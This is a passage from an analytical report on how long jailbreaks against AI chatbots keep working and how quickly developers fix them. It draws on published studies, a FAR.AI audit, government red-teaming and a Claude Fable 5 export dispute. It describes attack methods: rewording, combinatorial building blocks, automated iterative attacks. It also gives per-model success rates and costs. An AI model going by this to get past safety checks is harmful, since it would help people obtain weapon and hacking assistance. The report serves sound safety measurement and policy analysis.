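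People who report jailbreaks also have reputations to build. A jailbreak sounds more impressive if it works on every chatbot, produces weapon instructions and keeps working for months. Kuszmar's essay presents an industry-wide security problem, whereas CERT/CC called Inception and Liddle's jailbreak low in severity on their own. Both descriptions can be fair, because a jailbreak may do little damage by itself and still reveal a common weakness. But someone who saw only the essay would probably imagine something worse than someone who saw only the rating. However, researchers who exaggerate risk losing the trust of developers and colleagues, and the Ben-Gurion team and Barton-Cooper both made claims under their own names that the companies could dispute.

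Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic published a detailed account of repairing Claude Fable 5 when it badly needed to show that it could respond quickly. Announcing most repairs brings no such benefit and means admitting that a safeguard failed. A developer may therefore stay quiet about a fix whether it took two days or a year.

Nobody outside the companies can correct for these biases, because the secrecy agreements in the biology bounties hide both quick fixes and long delays. If most of the hidden jailbreaks were fixed quickly, the public record makes fixes look much slower than they are. But the hidden jailbreaks could also have taken longer to fix than the public ones, because researchers who have signed an agreement can't pressure the company by threatening to publish.

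The people most likely to do harm don't report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. They also cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. A developer usually can't start fixing an unreported jailbreak until its monitoring detects it or someone else finds the same technique, so these jailbreaks may last longer than any in the table.

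The cases are most useful as evidence that developers don't reliably answer people who report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper's account, if true, is enough to show this, and the Ben-Gurion team had similar trouble with other reports. The cases are much weaker evidence of how long fixes take. Only the Ben-Gurion case and the November retest include a later check, and in both it is unclear when, or whether, the developers tried to fix the jailbreak.

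## Repeated tests of known jailbreaks on deployed models

Single retests, such as those of Inception and the Ben-Gurion team's seven-month-old jailbreak, can't show how long jailbreaks usually last. Measuring that requires choosing a group of working jailbreaks in advance, retesting them all on set dates, and reporting the failures too. One team did roughly this in 2024. The tests from 2026 mostly compare different models at about the same time, so they are better evidence of how much protection varies between models than of when it changed.

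### Measuring how long jailbreaks last

Suppose a researcher has ten jailbreaks that all work on a chatbot. She retests them and finds that seven work on day 30, five on day 90 and four on day 180. The median survival time is the time by which half the jailbreaks have stopped working. Here it is between 30 and 90 days, because the fifth failure happened between those two tests. Testing every week would narrow the range.

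She can't calculate the average lifespan because four jailbreaks still work, but she can set a minimum. If each jailbreak had stopped working immediately after the last test it passed, the average would be 87 days, so the true average must be higher. Ten jailbreaks are also too few for a precise estimate. If half of them still work on day 90, the share of all similar jailbreaks that last that long could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

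The result also depends on what she counts as working. Suppose she sends each jailbreak 20 times on each date and compares three definitions.

| Successes needed to count as working | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 20 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | More than 180 days |
| At least 10 in 20 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | Between 30 and 90 days |
| At least 15 in 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 days or less |

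All three rows describe the same answers from the same chatbot. The top row matters most for dangerous requests, because a determined attacker can easily try 20 times. The bottom row better reflects the experience of someone who copies a jailbreak from social media and gives up after a refusal or two. If testers make only one attempt on each date, a jailbreak that rarely succeeds could appear to have stopped working on one date and to work again on the next.

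She also has to decide which version of a model to keep testing. Developers sell access to models under names such as GPT-4, and can point the same name at a new version. Testing the same version throughout shows whether the developer repaired it, while testing the version the name currently points to shows what most customers get. She should also ask the same questions without the jailbreak, because if the chatbot answers them anyway, its answers aren't evidence that the jailbreak works.

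Retesting a jailbreak could shorten the time it keeps working. Each attempt sends the jailbreak to the developer's servers, where monitoring may detect it, so one that researchers test heavily might stop working sooner than one that a few criminals use sparingly.

### Jailbreaks from online forums, 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

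The 240-day figure measures how long people could find the jailbreak, not how long it worked, since a website can display a jailbreak for years after it stops working. The researchers also measured the 95% success rate on versions of the models from March 2023, so it doesn't show whether the jailbreak would have worked on the version OpenAI was offering 240 days after somebody posted it.

The time since a jailbreak was posted publicly can also understate how long attackers have had it. One group of similar jailbreaks took 142 days to spread to Reddit from Discord, where people need an invitation to join a server. Users had asked each other not to post the jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection.

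A separate experiment by Shen and colleagues gives better evidence of how long jailbreaks worked. They tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest groups on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The researchers asked 390 questions, five times each, on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They also tested 129 less common jailbreaks.

| Average share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
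|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 55 common jailbreaks, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Most effective of the 55 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 129 less common jailbreaks, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Most effective of the 129 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The June version was barely safer than the March one, so a newer model didn't necessarily fix known jailbreaks. OpenAI evidently made an important change between June and November. On the November version, 39 of the 55 common jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time, including those that had been most effective before. Three of the less common ones still worked more than 80% of the time.

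In November, GPT-3.5 answered about 42% of the questions without a jailbreak but only 10% with one. The first figure is high because the questions included requests for legal advice and political campaign material, which the chatbot often answered. The second is low because the November version seems to have detected the jailbreaks themselves. When the researchers attached the jailbreaks that had stopped working to harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, the chatbot still refused.

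This protection depended partly on the wording. The team reworded the jailbreaks with several simple automated methods, which raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%. The best reworded jailbreak reached 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to outperform the original. OpenAI's change stopped dozens of jailbreaks, so it was more than an exact-prompt fix for a few famous ones, but it was well short of a complete technique fix.

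The experiment can't show how long each jailbreak lasted. The researchers collected jailbreaks until December 2023 and included the latest from each group, so some of the 55 may be newer than the June version of the model. If a jailbreak written in October worked on the March version, that shows the old version was vulnerable to a new attack, not that an old attack kept working. For jailbreaks already public in June, the fix came at some point in the 146 days between the two versions.

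Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, to three other organisations whose models they had tested, and to FlowGPT, a website where people shared jailbreaks. When they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, which makes the open-weight model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. They don't give the date they contacted OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the report could have contributed to the November change.

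### Fortnightly tests, January to August 2024

Chu, Liu and colleagues came closest to running the hypothetical experiment with ten jailbreaks. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), they tested 12 jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months, using 160 questions that covered 16 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people who checked 640 of its judgements agreed with about 95% of them.

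On GPT-3.5, the success rates of 11 of the 12 methods began to fall on 16 February 2024, the day OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. Jailbreaks written by people mostly stopped working, but three automated methods, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, remained fairly effective.

Those three methods generate and revise their own prompts, so they can produce a different jailbreak for each version of a model. The methods still worked after the update, but perhaps none of the earlier prompts did. Retesting PAIR's successful January prompts in March might have shown a much larger drop.

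Together, the two studies suggest that some of the delay came after OpenAI had built better protection. Shen and colleagues found that the 6 November 2023 version resisted most common jailbreaks, but according to Chu and colleagues, the default model name still pointed to the June version until 16 February. Customers who used that name therefore waited 102 days longer for a safer model than customers who chose the November version. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, since businesses need time to test their products on a new model. The delay applied to businesses that connected directly to the model, and people using ChatGPT itself may have got the new version sooner.

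GPT-4 changed much less. The model name referred to the June 2023 version throughout the seven months, and only two methods, Devmode v2 and Base64, became slightly less effective. Chu and colleagues think that OpenAI may have made minor updates without changing the version. Small changes could also be due to chance. With one answer to each of 160 questions, a success rate near 50% can easily be eight percentage points too high or too low.

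Chu and colleagues took one jailbreak in the series, AIM, from the website JailbreakChat, where it was among the three with the most votes. Shen and colleagues say the site stopped updating after May 2023, so AIM was almost certainly public by then. It got GPT-4 to answer 62% of the questions in the main comparison, and Chu and colleagues mention no decline for it in their fortnightly tests, which ended on 30 August 2024. Its exposure window on this version, counted from publication, was therefore probably at least 15 months.

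This is better evidence of a long window than the Inception retest, because it comes from 17 tests over seven months on a known version of the model. But GPT-4 answered 38% of the questions without a jailbreak, so AIM added only about 24 percentage points. Many of the questions were also on subjects like political campaigning, where an answer does little harm. By the end of the tests, OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which the team used as its judge, and the company may have decided not to fix the older one.

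Piet and colleagues, who took most of their jailbreaks from the same website, also thought jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, which is at least consistent with AIM lasting so long.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

In September 2025, a researcher at MATS, an AI safety training programme, found a universal jailbreak that combined techniques others had published. The researcher got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours, and took about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models tested. The researcher began reporting it that month to developers that had a way to receive reports, and later published results for 23 models in a forum post.

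The researcher tested 179 requests about CBRN weapons, explosives and hacking, sending each one both directly and inside the jailbreak. Where possible, each model answered once with reasoning, in which it works through a request in writing before answering, and once without. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. Only a perfect score for specific and convincing help counted as a success, so an answer with some dangerous information but a few gaps would have counted as a failure.

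The 23 models came from seven developers. OpenAI was not among them.

| Developer | Result with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped with all 179 requests; Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 with none |
| DeepSeek | All models tested helped with about 100% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro helped with 26 of 29 hacking requests without reasoning and 19 with it; Gemini 3.5 Flash was safer but still gave some harmful answers |
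| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick helped with about 100%; Muse Spark 1.1 with none |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 helped with 99.4% without reasoning and 23.5% with it; Kimi K3 with about 20% and none |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 gave one partly complete answer about hacking |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 was more resistant than older open-weight models |

The jailbreak obtained at least one fully harmful answer from 17 of the 21 models tested without reasoning. About ten months after the researcher built it, the unchanged prompt still worked on several current models. But some newer models from Anthropic and Meta refused every request. Since the jailbreak was the same for every model, the difference must come from the models and the safeguards around them.

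Protection could also vary by topic within one model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the jailbreak worked 57 percentage points more often for hacking requests than for other requests. Someone who retested it only with questions about biological weapons might have concluded that Google had mostly fixed it.

The three newer Claude models seem to have stopped the jailbreak in different ways. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned empty responses to about half the requests, which suggests that a classifier blocked them. Haiku 4.5 returned no empty responses, so the model itself probably refused. Opus 4.6 also answered 15 of the requests when the researcher asked them directly, usually explaining that the information was already public, but it answered none inside the jailbreak. Like GPT-3.5 in November 2023, it seems to have recognised the jailbreak as suspicious. However, a journalist described another jailbreak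 that worked on Opus 4.6 in October 2026.

The comparison between Claude models can't show that the researcher's report led to a fix. Anthropic changed a lot between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors, including refusal training and the classifiers around its models. Moonshot AI's models improved too, and the published account doesn't list which developers received a report. If models from a developer that received no report improved as much as models from one that did, general safety work would be the better explanation. To isolate the report's effect, the researcher would need dated tests of the same model version before and after sending it.

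The Grok results come closest to a before-and-after test. Grok 4 was among the models on which the jailbreak worked most reliably when the researcher tried it between September and November 2025. In the 2026 retest, Grok models resisted it much better, and the researcher thinks SpaceXAI added safeguards to deployed models. The company may have fixed this particular jailbreak, but it hasn't confirmed that. The earlier tests apparently didn't use the same measured procedure, so the size of the improvement is unknown. If the company did repair Grok 4, the exposure window ended between the last autumn 2025 test and the 2026 retest.

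Meta's newer model, Muse Spark 1.1, blocked all 179 jailbroken requests with reasoning on and 114 with reasoning off, and gave no fully harmful answers in either case. But Meta can't add that protection to the copies of Llama 4 Maverick that people have already downloaded.

### New combinations of old techniques

Retesting one prompt can miss techniques that still work in another form. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for such techniques in a safeguards audit by the non-profit FAR.AI, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tested 1,000 picked at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

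The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the team tested in three stages:

1. It tried every combination on eight requests in each area and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other requests in the same area, again keeping those that succeeded on at least half.
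3. It tried what remained on all 72 requests in the area. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

A jailbreak that worked only for hacking could therefore count as universal, a looser use of the word than Anthropic's. The main results, from June and July 2026, were as follows.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen combinations |
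|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The team estimated that a random search would cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The audit found no universal jailbreaks for the two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

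The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed, and in a check against human judgements, they missed 24% of real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2% of failures as successes. The team counted detailed, relevant answers to dangerous requests but didn't verify that the instructions would produce usable weapons.

Finding no working jailbreaks on a model doesn't prove that none exist. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a test of 1,000 random combinations would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. In a collection of 100 million, 0.3% is 300,000 jailbreaks. A number that large is less likely because the 500 combinations chosen to favour techniques with a good record also failed. But Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a jailbreak after each refusal, which they say can be particularly effective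 against the best-protected models. Those are also the methods that kept working after the GPT-3.5 update in 2024.

The audit offers indirect evidence of how long jailbreaks last. The researchers usually adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. Many of the adapted versions worked on two of the four leading models. So a technique can keep working after the prompt that popularized it has stopped working, as the rewording experiment with GPT-3.5 also suggested.

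But Timm and colleagues don't report testing the original prompts alongside their adaptations. Such a test would have shown directly how often developers had blocked the exact prompt but not the technique behind it. The paper also doesn't give the date when each technique became public, so nobody can calculate survival times from its results.

Their expectation about exact wording doesn't hold for every developer. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI describes testing three attacks, one of them a public jailbreak, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area tested. Kela had already found old jailbreaks working on DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and nearly all attempts succeeded against every DeepSeek model in the 23-model test. These tests covered different models and jailbreaks, but they all suggest that DeepSeek has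 done little to block known jailbreaks.

Retesting only one jailbreak can make a model look better protected than it is. Grok 4.5 resisted the September 2025 jailbreak almost completely, but FAR.AI's tester got 385 of 500 combinations to work on it. SpaceXAI may have made a narrow fix for the reported jailbreak, or its general improvements may have happened to cover that jailbreak but not many others.

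Biology is the one area where both tests suggest a broader improvement at SpaceXAI. Among the combinations FAR.AI chose, ten were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the earlier Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. In the 23-model test, the visible parts of Grok's reasoning often contained a warning label for biological risk just before a refusal. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards for biology, which stops many jailbreaks there without fixing the weaknesses they exploit.

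Protection like that of Claude and GPT seems to take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute it to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, which Anthropic began using in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A developer starting now might need less time because it could copy publicly described methods. But building these layers probably takes longer than adding one reported jailbreak to an existing classifier, so a developer without them may have no quick way to make a technique fix.

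On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI launched a public ranking based on the audit, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It plans to add new models as developers release them, which will show whether each generation is safer than the last. To measure how long jailbreaks survive, FAR.AI would also have to keep retrying the same combinations on the same models. It already has hundreds of working jailbreaks on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much better starting group than the ten in the invented example.

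### What each test can show

The table shows the jailbreaks' estimated age at the latest test, or "Unknown" if the researchers don't give the dates needed to work it out.

| Test | Jailbreak age at test | Models | Result | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, time online | Over 240 days for the oldest highly effective one | None retested on day 240 | Still available online | How long people could find it, not how long it worked |
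| Shen and colleagues, three versions | Unknown for individual jailbreaks | GPT-3.5 of March, June and November 2023 | Average success of 55 jailbreaks: 68.5%, 67.1%, 10.3% | That protection improved between two versions, but not the date or the cause |
| Chu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | At least 15 months for those from JailbreakChat; otherwise unknown | The version behind the default name, January to August 2024 | 11 of 12 methods weakened from 16 February | When customers using the default name got better protection |
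| Chu and colleagues, GPT-4 | At least 15 months for AIM; otherwise unknown | The June 2023 version, January to August 2024 | Little change | That one version stayed vulnerable for seven months |
| September 2025 jailbreak | About ten months for the newest models | 23 models from seven developers | From no successes to 100%, depending on the model | Differences between models, but not whether the report caused them |
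| Timm and colleagues | New combinations; age of the techniques unknown | Four leading models and three older ones, June and July 2026 | Hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; none on the Claude and GPT models | Whether known techniques still work in new forms, but not how long any one jailbreak lasts |
| *Security Stress Test* | Unknown | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success rates of 98% to 100% | That a public jailbreak worked on this model, but not for how long |

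## Fixes made with government testers or under government pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both work with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and give them access that other outsiders don't have. Government testers meet regularly with the developers' engineers, while a stranger who emails a jailbreak to a developer may get only an automatic reply. These two bodies should therefore be better able than other outsiders to persuade a developer to fix a jailbreak quickly.

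That work is voluntary, but in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. This was the first time it had used such powers against an AI model.

### One business day for two software flaws

Burges Salmon mentioned the only precise repair time from government testing, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the details. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that visits websites and does tasks for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws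 within one business day.

So OpenAI can check a report and release a fix in a day when it trusts the people reporting. But this is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the user would have been the victim and part of the problem was ordinary software. The attack also needed several steps to succeed in a row, so OpenAI could have stopped it by fixing one of them without making the model harder to hijack. OpenAI doesn't mention whether CAISI tried the attack again.

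### More than a dozen reports without dates

From May 2025, AISI worked with OpenAI on jailbreaks, testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI let the testers try unreleased safeguards, use versions of the models with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

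AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to the rest by training its classifiers further. AISI then tested the strengthened system, and the cycle repeated. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

OpenAI gives no dates for individual reports. Because the meetings were weekly, some fixes probably took only days, but a difficult jailbreak could have gone unfixed for a month. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

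Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. It reports that both bodies tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and the teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

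Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses that the testers found. It calls these prompt injection, but they look more like jailbreaks because the attacks aimed to get harmful requests past a classifier. It restructured its safeguards in response to a more sophisticated universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers had also recently used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences when it published its account.

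Anthropic gives no repair times either. A repair time for the restructuring would be hard to compare with the others anyway, because a new design takes longer than a patch and protects against more. A developer judged only on how fast it closes each report would therefore have a reason to choose the patch.

Both government bodies have publicly supported these accounts. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, said CAISI's research had led to concrete security improvements, and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed the two posts. Both referred readers to the companies' websites for details, so the companies are the main source for how well their own repairs went, even where an independent tester was present throughout.

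### Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

By 2026 AISI was also testing safeguards against hacking. In April it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

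OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, did no better at first. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and AISI tested it again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact.

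OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. This claim covers only the jailbreaks AISI had found, and AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI promised further testing, but it doesn't say how long each repair took or whether AISI retested the released version.

OpenAI is more definite about four private testing organisations, which got access on 3 June. It says it mitigated all their findings before launch. If the launch was on 9 July, each repair took at most 36 days, and any jailbreak found in the last week was fixed within that week. The 36 days are an upper limit, not a typical time. They also apply to a model that was about to be released, when engineers had a deadline and few customers to disrupt.

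A repair can stop one attack without stopping others, as OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks shows. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks and tried the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time before repairs and 0% afterwards. But OpenAI gives that last figure only for "this attack", and AISI kept finding others.

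AISI's results also show that GPT-5.6 Sol had weaknesses that FAR.AI's audit missed. The audit tried a fixed list of combinations and found no universal jailbreaks, while AISI's testers could revise an attack after each failure. They could also read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't see, so an outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours to succeed.

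### Time to find a jailbreak and time to fix it

The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is the expert time needed to find a new universal jailbreak. AISI's Xander Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually takes many requests.

This measure is the time it takes to find a jailbreak, which doesn't determine how long the jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that took six months to find can work for a year because nobody fixes it. Someone can also break a model in an afternoon even though its developer fixes every reported jailbreak by the next day.

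The two times together determine how often attackers have a working jailbreak. Suppose one team works round the clock, needs *F* hours to find a universal jailbreak, and uses it for *L* hours until the developer fixes it. If the team starts looking for a replacement only then, it has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

*L* / (*L* + *F*).

| Time to find a new jailbreak | Developer fixes each one in a day | Developer fixes each one in 30 days |
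|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 80% | 99% |
| 600 hours | 4% | 55% |

Fast repair helps most when a model is already hard to break. If a model takes 600 hours to break, cutting the repair time from a month to a day removes almost all of this team's access. If it takes six hours, the same cut has little effect, and the developer would have to fix every jailbreak within 40 minutes to keep the team from having a working one more than 10% of the time.

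Real attackers may look for a spare jailbreak before they need one, which would raise all four figures, while account bans would lower them. Most people also have no expert team. Someone who copies jailbreaks from the internet depends on others to publish them, so a quick fix may protect against that person even if the model is easy to jailbreak.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the tester. It can fall because the tester has better tools or knows the developer's safeguards from earlier rounds of testing, even if the safeguards haven't weakened. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes it as the start of an era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. During such a period, testers could find jailbreaks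 in fewer hours even if a developer had improved its safeguards considerably.

AISI also tested Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Yet Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, or if it worked against an earlier version of the safeguards.

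### Claude Fable 5, from launch to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever used. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

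| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic cuts off everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic announces its new classifier |
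| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order of 2 June called for companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and for the government to set up a clearinghouse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later, without waiting for the clearinghouse. Compliance was formally voluntary, but some officials were already annoyed with the company when the jailbreak report arrived.

The report came from Amazon. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials a few days after the launch to say his researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS mentions several other companies whose researchers reportedly did the same, but Anthropic's account names only Amazon.

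On 12 June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told Anthropic to take down both models that day or face a ban on foreign users. A source close to Anthropic said the officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the security risk. Some officials complained that they couldn't immediately reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The same source said the company was in touch within 15 minutes and Amodei was on the phone within an hour.

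Amodei did not take the models down, and the Commerce Department issued its order later that day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic then sent a group of security experts to Washington for hours of meetings. The group included Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had urged colleagues in March not to release an earlier version of Mythos yet. People familiar with the talks told Hindustan Times that some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the launch and its communication with the White House better. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described only a "fragile truce" when Fable 5 came back.

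### What Anthropic changed and who tested it

The fix was the new classifier. Anthropic says it lets Amazon's technique through in fewer than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, which is more outside checking than most jailbreak fixes get. The public knows the result only from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts CAISI made, whether CAISI tried rewordings, or whether Amazon's researchers, who knew the technique best, tried to get past the new classifier.

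One part of the Commerce Department imposed export controls because of a gap in safeguards that another part, CAISI, later judged extremely good, if Anthropic has represented CAISI fairly. Both judgements could be right, because a strong system can have one serious gap, but they suggest that the government acted before its own specialists had finished assessing the danger.

### The dispute over what Anthropic should have done

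Officials thought they had good reason to hurry. Anthropic itself had been warning for months that models like Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on a large scale. The administration had now heard from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner" that people could get around the public version's safeguards. An official with that information on a Friday afternoon couldn't easily tell whether the gap was minor or disastrous.

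Anthropic answered that the reported jailbreak was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In a statement quoted by Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, the company also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably true if any jailbreak justifies a recall, but it would not be true of a standard based on severity, which officials may have thought they were applying.

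Independent researchers who analysed Amazon's report concluded that Amazon had not fully jailbroken the model or used it to write the code needed for a cyberattack. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 did produce code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. These accounts are compatible, since code can demonstrate a flaw and still fall well short of a usable attack. Executives and cabinet members could easily miss that difference when discussing the findings by phone.

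It is unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. CNAS writes that the order came after the company "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model", which isn't the same as refusing. Hindustan Times describes the ultimatum as a demand to withdraw the models. If the source close to Anthropic is right about the lack of details, engineers couldn't have written a reliable fix in those 90 minutes, because they wouldn't have known what to block. Anthropic could have switched the model off, but chose not to until the government's order.

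Officials also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible. One told Axios that the company "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork". The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* infers from such remarks that the government might be demanding models that nobody can jailbreak, and argues that no developer can provide one. The Decoder is right about the technology, as Anthropic had conceded at launch, but the demand is its own interpretation of the remarks. The official may have meant only that Anthropic should have prepared the government for a jailbreak it knew was likely.

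More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, the critic of secrecy agreements, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were good at finding vulnerabilities but not uniquely good, and that the controls took useful tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Their argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic could fix the jailbreak, because leaving it unfixed for a few weeks adds little danger if other models offer the same help.

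### Why 18 days isn't a repair time

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and customers got the model back a day later. The 18 days don't show how long Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak, because in that time the company also reviewed Amazon's evidence, compared Fable 5 with eight other models, waited for CAISI's tests and negotiated with several parts of the government. Anthropic doesn't give the dates when it began training the classifier or when the classifier was ready.

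The engineering may have taken only a small part of the time. Sangfor's automated system needs less than a day to retrain its filter against a new threat. Anthropic's task was harder because its classifier has to separate dangerous hacking from ordinary programming for far more users, but Anthropic also had more staff and a much stronger reason to hurry. Anything from two days to two weeks seems plausible for the engineering.

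The return of Mythos 5 is good evidence that the schedule depended on more than engineering. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the government approved it for some US organisations four days before Fable 5. Officials were evidently deciding whom they trusted with the model as well as whether the classifier worked.

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its repairs for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research. Agreeing on these terms may have taken longer than retraining a classifier, partly because the White House and Anthropic had been in conflict for months over military use of Claude and other matters.

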